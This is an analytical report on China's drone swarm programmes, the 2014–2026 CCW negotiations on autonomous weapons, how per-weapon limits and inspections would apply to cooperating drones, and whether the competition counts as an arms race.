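On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed footage of a swarm system called Atlas. It consists of a command vehicle, a support vehicle and a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, which bears the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. A single operator can supposedly control up to 96 drones, the full load of two launch vehicles.

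At that rate, launching all 48 drones takes 141 seconds. If they flew at 100 kilometres an hour, the first would be almost four kilometres away when the last took off, so the early ones would have to circle or take a longer route for all 48 to arrive together.

The demonstration used three similar-looking targets on a test range. CCTV reported that Atlas scouted them, identified one as a command vehicle by itself and launched drones that hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, said on camera that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and that "we" would now carry out an autonomous strike, so it is unclear whether a person gave an order between the identification and the strike. One correct choice is also weak evidence, because a random guess among three targets would be right a third of the time. Six correct choices in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the odds of guessing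 all six are 1 in 729.

According to CCTV, people set the order in which the drones fly to suit the mission. Reconnaissance drones can go first, and jamming drones can fly ahead of the attack drones. In flight, the drones share information and adjust their positions to keep formation and avoid collisions. But the strike was on a single vehicle, so it did not show drones dividing several targets among themselves, as Golden Horde's bombs did.

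On 20 January, CCTV broadcast the 200-drone test by the National University of Defence Technology, which is affiliated with the PLA. NDTV's *Chinese army showcases 200 drone swarm controlled by single operator* relayed the claim that such drones can divide tasks by algorithm and scout several targets at once. To judge whether the test showed cooperative targeting, an outsider would need to know how many targets there were, how the drones divided them and how many they hit.

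DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, called the test a technical milestone on a scale that American systems have not publicly matched. Launching fixed-wing drones from several vehicles at once is harder than flying quadcopters in a light show, because a fixed-wing drone can't hover to let another pass. But the number of drones per operator is a poor measure of progress, because an operator can control more drones by making fewer decisions about each one.

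Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. This is presumably the same test, but the site doesn't mention that the claim came from Chinese state television.

Both headline numbers predate 2026. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, describes a CETC test reported in 2020 with a vehicle that could also launch 48 fixed-wing drones. In May 2021 CCTV reported a CETC launcher for up to 200. Wang Mingliang, a Chinese air force colonel, called that test a very important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that it was not one yet. Any improvement in Chinese swarms since then is probably mostly in the software, which is hard to judge from film.

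### CETC's five criteria

In a September 2026 article, CETC's own research institute warned that flying hundreds of drones together easily impresses people but does not make a swarm effective in combat. It proposed five criteria for judging swarms and listed what China had achieved and what was still missing for each. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, summarises the article.

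| Criterion | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Groups of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | The same for mixed groups under heavy jamming |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine detections to find and locate targets, even camouflaged ones | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning and decisions | Large groups change formation, plan routes and reallocate tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
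| Mission execution | Swarms scout, strike and assess the damage | Joint work between air, land and sea machines and between services |
| Learning | Software improves through trial and error and simulated opponents | Learning without human help during operations |

The strongest Chinese claim of cooperative targeting is in the middle column. The institute says China has "fully mastered" coordination of large fixed-wing swarms, including "dynamic task allocation", but the summary gives no test results. If "dynamic task allocation" means the drones reassign targets in flight, the claimed capability goes well beyond that of the groups of three to ten reported in Ukraine.

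The right-hand column is more credible because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own field. Most of these weaknesses would matter more in a war than on a test range, since an enemy would jam the drones, hide among clutter and change tactics.

The criteria also lack pass marks. A survivability test might remove 12 of 48 drones in mid-flight, count how many targets the others still hit, and compare the result with that of drones following fixed orders. Without such a standard, a manufacturer can claim success on all five criteria.

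The institute complained of duplicated work and too much hype. It called for common standards, more work on resistance to jamming and more realistic drills. As a large supplier, CETC could gain from standards that drive out smaller rivals, but others have made similar complaints. Ditter reports that PLA experts blamed scattered early research for leaving China behind the United States in drones. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) reports that analysts fear duplicated efforts could slow the PLA's work on defences against drones.

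Another state-owned company is already advertising a system for mixed groups. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the company's upgraded Hongshan software can link drones, ground vehicles and boats. The airshow opens in Zhuhai on 7 December. Linking different machines is easier than getting them to share targets under jamming, so a display there would not show that the problem CETC described has been solved.

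### Procurement notices, patents and papers

PLA procurement documents are more useful than films in one respect, because they aren't meant to impress foreigners. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from CSET at Georgetown University, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They include requests for software to merge sensor data and for systems to help people make decisions, including decisions about targets. The Decoder's summary of the study also lists drone swarms among the military uses of AI in the requests.

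A request shows what an army wants, and perhaps what it lacks. The requests for decision aids suggest that the PLA is still paying to make human decisions faster, even though its theorists write about machines taking over. A contract award is somewhat better evidence because it means the PLA chose a supplier, but it doesn't prove that the supplier delivered something that works. CSET has studied 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. It also points to *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

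Product literature and patents offer hints about smaller firms. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a drone data link with a range of 100 kilometres and a radar-absorbing coating whose documents cite a Chinese patent. Xuzhou Shuotai offers a camera module for small quadcopters with "autonomous target recognition". Hosford argues that civilian customers would have little use for such products, which seems right. However, target recognition is not evidence that drones can coordinate, and a patent does not show that a product performs well.

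Hosford also quotes CETC engineers who said on state television that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian companies make this more credible. That seems generous, since companies seeking the same contracts have the same reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear whether the engineers meant losing only the link to the operator or the links between the drones as well.

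Ditter examined Chinese military and technical writings from 2020 to 2024 and found that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms with an invasion of Taiwan in mind, for either an amphibious assault or a blockade. The writers also worry about swarms attacking Chinese ships, which would be a serious danger to an invasion fleet crossing the strait. Chinese institutes are therefore studying how to detect, jam, destroy and hide from swarms. Ditter attributes the Chinese effort partly to fear of American progress in drones.

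A financial report quoted by Ditter estimated Chinese demand for military drones at 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) in 2023 and expected it to exceed 10 billion yuan a year by the end of 2025. But the report assumed that China spends about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does, so its estimate isn't evidence that China is matching American spending.

### Intelligentised warfare

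CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* explains that Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. Informatised forces use networks and data to command units and aim weapons precisely. Intelligentised forces would add artificial intelligence to sensing, deciding and attacking, and Ditter reports that PLA analysts believe the intelligentised era has already begun. In 2022 President Xi Jinping called for "speeding up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026).

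The doctrine also holds that war is becoming too fast for people to manage unaided. A 2021 article in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, estimated that the time from observing a situation to acting on it fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, armed drones supposedly made the process almost instantaneous. The article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience were already too slow.

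The article's figures imply that the cycle became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, but they come from different wars and probably from different kinds of attack. The last example also doesn't show that people had become too slow. A drone carrying both a camera and a missile saves time because nobody has to pass the target's position to another aircraft, and its pilot can still decide whether to fire.

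A more recent article, published in PLA Daily in October 2026, sounds more radical. It said the traditional *youren* way of striking no longer suited a fast, intelligentised battlefield. *Youren* can be translated as "human-led", but it also means "crewed", and Chinese military writers routinely use it to distinguish crewed aircraft from drones. The sentence may therefore argue for replacing crewed platforms without removing people from decisions. English summaries that choose "human-led" can make the PLA seem more willing to give up control than it is.

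Other PLA writing explicitly keeps people in charge. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), *PLA Daily* preferred a model in which people plan and AI executes, because software works within preset limits and often lacks originality. This model could still allow autonomous weapons, because an officer could plan an attack by choosing an area and a type of target, and software could execute the plan by finding and attacking the targets.

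In April 2023, PLA Daily (2023) also acknowledged that unmanned platforms had limited intelligence and autonomy and were not yet suited to a fast and fiercely contested battlefield. CETC's claims of mastery came only three years later. Progress that fast is possible, but the change in tone may also partly reflect that CETC is a supplier, while the newspaper was writing as a military critic.

### Lessons from other people's wars

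China studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026). Ditter finds that Chinese writers draw lessons from both sides and apply them to Taiwan. These writers credit drones with reducing casualties and costs, and with helping weaker forces fight stronger ones.

The PLA may also be drawing lessons from foreign wars that confirm what it already believes. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that the PLA's faith in intelligentised warfare and its investment in swarms shape how it interprets foreign conflicts, and that its culture discourages departures from high-level policy. For example, Ditter reports that Chinese writers concluded from recent wars that swarms are superior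 to single drones. But most of those writings predate Ukraine's first reported group missions in April 2024, and strikes in Ukraine still depend mainly on large numbers of separate drones and human pilots.

Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that *PLA Daily* drew a similar conclusion from the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. The newspaper said AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and called it "inevitable" that the PLA would adopt the technology.

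### Faster officers or firmer control

A doctrine that emphasises speed is in tension with the way the Communist Party controls its army. Each PLA unit has a party committee that oversees major decisions, and its commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Xi has centralised power further. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, argues that this centralisation runs counter to the PLA's own doctrine, which prescribes mission command, where a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates.

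*PLA Daily* published at least four articles between late July and November 2026 on giving front-line commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). On 2 November two air force researchers described Delta, the Ukrainian system for sharing data about targets. Troops who use it can attack a target in their assigned area without asking again if they already have the authority. The researchers wrote that time had become scarcer than firepower.

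That article appeared on the newspaper's page about foreign armed forces. A commentary of 18 October had gone further and proposed changes to command arrangements. In it, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities while seeking approval from each level of command. They wanted a front-line unit's authority to widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They would keep larger operations under central command, and according to the summary of the commentary in PLA Daily, unified central command is a precondition for everything else.

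Approval can easily take longer than the attack. If four levels of command each need five minutes, approval takes 20 minutes, whereas a Swarm-2 vehicle can launch all its drones in less than two and a half. The October proposal would save most of that time, but a person or a machine has to determine that a sudden threat exists. If the trigger were a sensor reading, a false alarm would allow local units to fire just when Beijing might most want to hold them back.

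In *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) conclude that the PLA's dual command could limit rapid response and initiative in wartime. They also expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that were not planned in advance. Cooperative munitions are most useful against such targets, so swarms might help correct this weakness. Better software would help if PLA units are slow to find and assign targets, but not if they are waiting for permission.

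Jones and colleagues relied partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries that have dealt directly with the PLA. The interviewees have first-hand knowledge, but most serve China's rivals. Timothy Heath of RAND has similarly criticized divided command. Egypt Independent reports that other experts rejected Heath's wider conclusions, arguing that Xi clearly intends to take Taiwan, by force if necessary. That objection concerns China's intentions and does not show that its officers can decide quickly.

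Central control might even make autonomous weapons more attractive to the party. Leaders who distrust their officers could write the rules of engagement in Beijing and let software apply them, leaving local commanders little discretion. A playbook would suit that approach. But if jamming cut the swarm off, the leaders could no longer change the rules or recall the drones, and a party so concerned with obedience might find that hard to accept. The published debate is about officers' authority and doesn't settle how much the PLA would delegate to machines.

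### The advantage in manufacturing

China's industrial lead is much better documented than its drone swarms. Ditter cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese companies control 90 per cent of the world market for consumer drones. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of an argument by Andreas Urbanski, a former manager in military hardware production at Airbus. China also makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. Hosford writes that China is also far ahead in batteries, which determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry.

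Some of this industry is turning to cheap military aircraft. Deng (2026), in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the exhibits in Zhuhai will include two new low-cost drones designed for mass production. This too is a state media account, from *Global Times*.

Large numbers of drones can replace some coordination. Suppose planners assign two drones to each of 24 fixed targets, and defenders shoot down 12 of the 48 at random. On average, only about 1.4 targets would lose both their drones. A sophisticated network could reassign surviving drones to cover those targets, but a country that makes drones cheaply might do better to send a few more. Coordination would help more against moving targets, such as ships at sea.

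Most of these figures measure civilian production, and they do not show that the PLA has more networked munitions than the United States. Ditter points out that factory output doesn't show what the PLA can do with its drones. The evidence that China leads is therefore strong for the capacity to build drones quickly in large numbers, but much weaker for weapons that share targets.

### Swarms that have not been to war

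In April 2025 the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute concluded that the PLA had not fully realised either swarm tactics or the pairing of drones with crewed forces. According to The Washington Times (2025), the institute thought the PLA's ideas about swarms were probably more mature than those about pairing, and more likely to see use in a near-term conflict. This assessment is a reasonable middle position between the television claims and outright dismissal, but it predates the Atlas broadcast by almost a year.

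The PLA's lack of combat experience matters because wars expose problems that tests miss. For example, the PLA can learn from the war in Ukraine which radio frequencies Russia jams, but not how Chinese drones would perform against American or Taiwanese jamming. In May 2026 an official Chinese article gave what The Star called a rare warning about training with new equipment, and urged commanders to use such equipment boldly in complicated conditions.

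American swarms are hardly better tested, and Jones and colleagues stress that every military, including the US military, would face serious problems in a war between major powers. But they also warn of corruption in China, including defective weapons and falsified training certificates and evaluation reports. If such practices extend to swarm trials, even the PLA's commanders may not know how well their drones work.

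## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

While the United States, China and Russia were developing these weapons, their diplomats were in Geneva discussing whether to limit them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 members include every major military power, so the talks are a fair test of whether states will restrain themselves. In November 2026, after twelve years of meetings, the members agreed to write a document on autonomous weapons but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

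### From informal meetings to a draft text

Each CCW protocol covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. Supporters of new rules often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol.

CCW members held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's instructions became more specific only slowly. According to CCW (2022), members told it in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument here can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code.

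The Dutch chair of the group then led three years of work on a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United States and Russia resisted. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on the last day of the group's final session that their opposition had made diplomats doubt there would be any agreement.

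The group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, complained that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of existing law.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

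The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with rival plans for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The United States proposed a non-binding document and a five-year timetable. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compares these plans with the official final document.

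| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | Document of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

According to Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

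At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The change of verb may matter less than the hours spent on it suggest. The 2021 mandate already used "elaborate", and in 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the Geneva group doesn't know whether it is. The loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" is therefore probably the greater setback for supporters of a treaty.

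The group is to set out in a document how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Its 2028 report is to recommend a legal status for the document, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story on the outcome under the headline *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, which could mislead because the deadline is for the group's report. A protocol would still need to be adopted and ratified.

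Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The mandate is a step forward because the experts will now write a document instead of a list of possible elements. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to the legal news service Jurist.

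The outcome is weak evidence of restraint. Agreeing to negotiate would have placed little legal constraint on the objectors, because each could have vetoed the text or declined to join the finished protocol. Their refusal suggests that they wanted to avoid even the political pressure of a treaty that others had signed. Russia's refusal may have been less deliberate, since its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

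### What the governments want

The United States argued in its November paper that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The United States has long held this position. In December 2021 an American official rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that the law of war already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations.

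Russia also contends that existing law covers these weapons. It wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and to proceed only by consensus, positions that Jurist traces to a 2024 Russian paper. Israel opposes binding rules too, and argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough.

China's position has been less clear. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as no human involvement at any stage and no way to stop them after launch. If a weapon had to have every feature on the list to be banned, adding an abort command would exempt it. Such a rule would leave China free to develop most of the swarms that its state companies advertise.

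Accounts of the November conference do not describe Ukraine's position. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined, so Ukraine would probably hesitate to accept drone limits that Russia refuses.

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a looser test than firm support. Governments also differ on how much control people must keep. According to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), France says it bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral said that control varies with the system and the situation. That sounds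 close to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, although the two countries present their policies very differently.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state can vote, considers disarmament matters before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
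|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The Assembly figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) and *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Attendance differs between the committee and the full Assembly, so the drop from 166 to 156 does not by itself show that support fell. The 2025 resolution expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

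The October 2026 resolution called on CCW members to move on to negotiations, and 92 per cent of those voting supported it. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. A state with no such weapons gives up little by voting yes, so the votes are much better evidence of how widely governments want rules than of whether the states building the weapons would accept them.

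Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. 日本時事新聞 similarly objects that a protocol without these powers and North Korea would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

### Rules for one weapon, applied to many

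According to the elements adopted in September, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also suitably limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. The text gives no figures for these limits. For weapons that cooperate, the effect of the limits depends largely on whether they apply to each weapon or to the whole group.

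Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system may consist of a single weapon or several that work together as a unit, so fifty linked drones could count as one system.

Limits on each drone would achieve much less. A commander could restrict every drone to 30 minutes of flight but launch a new one every 20 minutes. If each drone passes its target data to the next, 36 launches can keep a hunt going for 12 hours without any drone exceeding its limit. Area limits add up in the same way. Fifty drones limited to four square kilometres each can together search 200 square kilometres, and when a moving vehicle crosses a boundary, the neighbouring drone can take over tracking it.

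A list of permitted targets also needs to apply to the group as a whole, because a drone approved to attack radars might direct one approved to attack tanks to a target that neither would have attacked alone.

Counting attacks is harder. A one-way attack drone can attack only once, so a limit on attacks per weapon would have no effect. The rule could instead allow a group of 100 drones 20 attacks in total, but if jamming split the group into halves that couldn't communicate, each half might use the full allowance, making 40 attacks in all. Designers could prevent this by giving 20 of the drones one permission each and requiring a drone to give up its permission before another could use it. The total could then never exceed 20, but commanders might well dislike losing a permission whenever its holder was shot down or a message failed to arrive.

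An order to stop can also fail because only some of the drones receive it, which couldn't happen with one bomb. If 90 of the 100 drones receive the order and drop out, the remaining ten may treat the abandoned targets as available and bid for them. The attack would be smaller, but it might still hit the target the commander wanted to spare. The software would have to treat a cancelled target differently from one whose attacker has disappeared, and the ten drones would need some way to learn which targets had been cancelled.

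Existing law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If each of 50 strikes has a 2 per cent chance of killing one civilian, the risk from any single strike may look acceptable, but the whole attack would kill one civilian on average. Software that approves strikes separately could miss that total.

A commander can't judge expected harm without some idea of what the weapons will do. The ICRC wants an explicit ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. It says the ban had wide support but was left out of the final text. Such a rule would have to specify what people must predict about a group of weapons. Golden Horde's planners couldn't have predicted which bomb would hit which target, but that uncertainty was harmless if every target was on an approved list. It would make more sense to require commanders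 to foresee what the group might attack and how much damage it could do.

The September text also excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out decides the specific target and the timing. Swarmer says that in its main kind of mission in Ukraine, an operator marks the targets and software assigns the drones. Such a mission may fall under the rules if the software also chooses when to strike, but an operator's order to strike might take it outside them. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda is "very narrow" and omits much of the AI used in war, particularly software that generates targets. If a person approves a long list of such targets in seconds, a highly automated group of drones could remain outside the rules.

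Many states are already legally required to review new weapons, and those reviews might catch some of these problems. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to wording that could make the draft's provisions on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life seem less important than the rest. Those provisions are among the most important for cooperating weapons, because a software update can change how a group behaves long after the first review.

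### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Some proposals aimed specifically at swarms are based on their capacity to kill large numbers of people. Kallenborn has argued since 2020 that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they can cause mass harm without human control over whom they hit. Governments that accepted this argument could treat such swarms more like chemical or biological weapons, with a strong taboo against them and measures to stop their spread.

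A UN commission's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any later weapon with comparable destructive effect. It does not consider whether a weapon can be controlled. A thousand small drones with a kilogram of explosive each would carry one tonne in total, while the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. This comparison understates the danger, because drones that seek out people would kill far more per kilogram than a single blast. Whether a swarm meets the definition therefore depends heavily on the number of drones and their targeting.

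Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, defends the label on somewhat different grounds. Software needs much less skill to attack people indiscriminately than to find a camouflaged tank among friendly vehicles, so Choussat expects weapons for mass killing to be feasible before truly capable battlefield swarms, and thinks weaker states or terrorists would gain more from them than the great powers would. Choussat also considers swarms more precise and controllable than other non-nuclear weapons of mass destruction, which would make them a more useful threat. This view is hard to reconcile with Kallenborn's emphasis on lack of control.

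The argument has a further weakness if it is meant to apply to all swarms, because the danger comes from numbers and indiscriminate targeting, and cooperation adds efficiency. Three drones that divide a trench line among themselves are a swarm, but they could not destroy a city. A thousand drones that each attack any person they detect might kill a great many people without communicating with each other.

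Nothing reported from combat so far comes close to Choussat's scenario, and Choussat notes that 75 per cent of some types of drone now fail to reach their targets. Choussat expects defences to become less effective as autonomy improves, because drones that need no link to a pilot are harder to jam. That is plausible for jamming, but the forecast concerns an untested weapon, and defenders will also adapt.

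The label could even delay agreement, since armed forces that want small groups of drones to attack tanks or ships would resist having them classed with nerve gas. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people seems more practical. It would cover the mass-killing scenario without requiring states to agree on what a swarm is, although it would not protect civilians from a weapon that misidentified a bus as an ammunition lorry.

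### What inspectors could count

Any of these limits would be hard to verify if it existed only in software. An inspector might find that a drone's program allows attacks only on radars, but its owner could load another program an hour later. The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if the program changes. A later inspection would then reveal an altered program, unless the owner had restored the original first. Governments would also hesitate to show their software to rivals, who could study it for ways to deceive the weapon. Checking after a strike is no easier, as the Libyan case showed.

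Inspectors could count hardware instead. Cold War agreements limited missiles and launchers, and the START treaty of 1991 counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. States could likewise count each launch vehicle as carrying its full load. China's Swarm-2 carries 48 drones, so a limit of 20 such vehicles would cap a single launch from them at 960 drones, whatever software the drones used. Larger munitions, such as glide bombs and cruise missiles, would also be fairly easy to count in depots.

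The method works badly for small drones. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched drones from lorries, and inspectors couldn't count every lorry in a country as a launcher. Choussat points out that drones use parts from consumer supply chains and have legitimate civilian and military uses, so there is no clear point at which to intervene.

Random checks could help enforce a ban on a physical feature. If 5 per cent of the weapons in a depot had a forbidden component, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Radio links between munitions, the obvious component to ban, would be a poor choice because ordinary drones use them to relay video and avoid collisions, and a ban might encourage armies to build drones that find targets on their own and that nobody can recall. Requiring munitions to carry a working abort receiver would do more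 for human control. Inspectors could check that the receiver was there, but not that its owner would leave it switched on in a war.

States could also announce large exercises and invite observers, who could count the drones in the air and the people controlling them. This would make it harder to exaggerate or hide the size of a force, even if the observers learned nothing about how the drones divided targets among themselves.

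A rule can still have value without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but doctors can examine the injuries of a soldier blinded by a laser. An autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one, so a government that suspected its rival of breaking a limit on autonomy would have much less evidence, and might abandon the limit too, on suspicion alone.

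## Do the cases amount to an arms race?

Governments that suspect each other of cheating may keep arming even when both would rather stop. Officials, campaigners and arms makers often call the competition in autonomous weapons an arms race, but scholars use the term more narrowly. In that narrower sense, Russia and Ukraine are racing in attack drones and the defences against them, but not in weapons that share targets. The United States and China are clearly competing and may be at the start of a race, but the funding granted so far does not prove it.

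### Four tests

In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray defined an arms race as a relationship in which two or more parties see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their arms rapidly, and shape their forces with attention to what the others have done and may do. For an arms race in one class of weapon, both sides must also be acquiring that class. Without this condition, a general arms race between two states would count as a race in every weapon either of them bought.

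Rivalry is usually easy to establish, but pace is harder because it requires deciding how fast is unusual. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses thresholds from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent. In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Jennings (1974), a US Army colonel, set a lower threshold of 5 per cent a year for at least three years, with a matching increase by the rival.

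The Cold War between 1947 and 1973 just qualifies as an arms race by Jennings's threshold, but not by Wallace's. Jennings found that American spending grew by about 6 per cent a year over that period, and Soviet spending by 5 per cent on announced figures or 7 per cent on Western estimates. When spending is measured as a share of national income, most of the period doesn't look like a race at all. Averaging over a long period can also make a short race hard to see. Before the First World War, military spending by eight powers rose by about 7 per cent a year over three decades, but by about 14 per cent in the last few years.

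The hardest test to apply is whether states are reacting to a rival. Gray warned in a 1971 article, excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, that it is extremely difficult to separate decisions aimed at a rival from those taken for domestic reasons. The same collection summarises Barry Buzan's three explanations for why states arm: a rival's actions, domestic pressures and technology itself. In the technological explanation, states keep replacing old weapons because some future enemy might otherwise gain an advantage. Buzan reserves "arms racing" for the extreme case and accepts that rapid innovation makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary modernisation.

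Gray later suggested, in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), that the concept of an arms race might be "mainly metaphor", although he still thought the United States and the Soviet Union were in one. He argued that Soviet planners responded to the overall level of American defence spending and to the tactical details of particular weapons, but much less to individual major programmes. If China behaves the same way, it could adjust its defence budget in response to American spending without developing any swarm in response to an American one.

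*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a related idea, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat.

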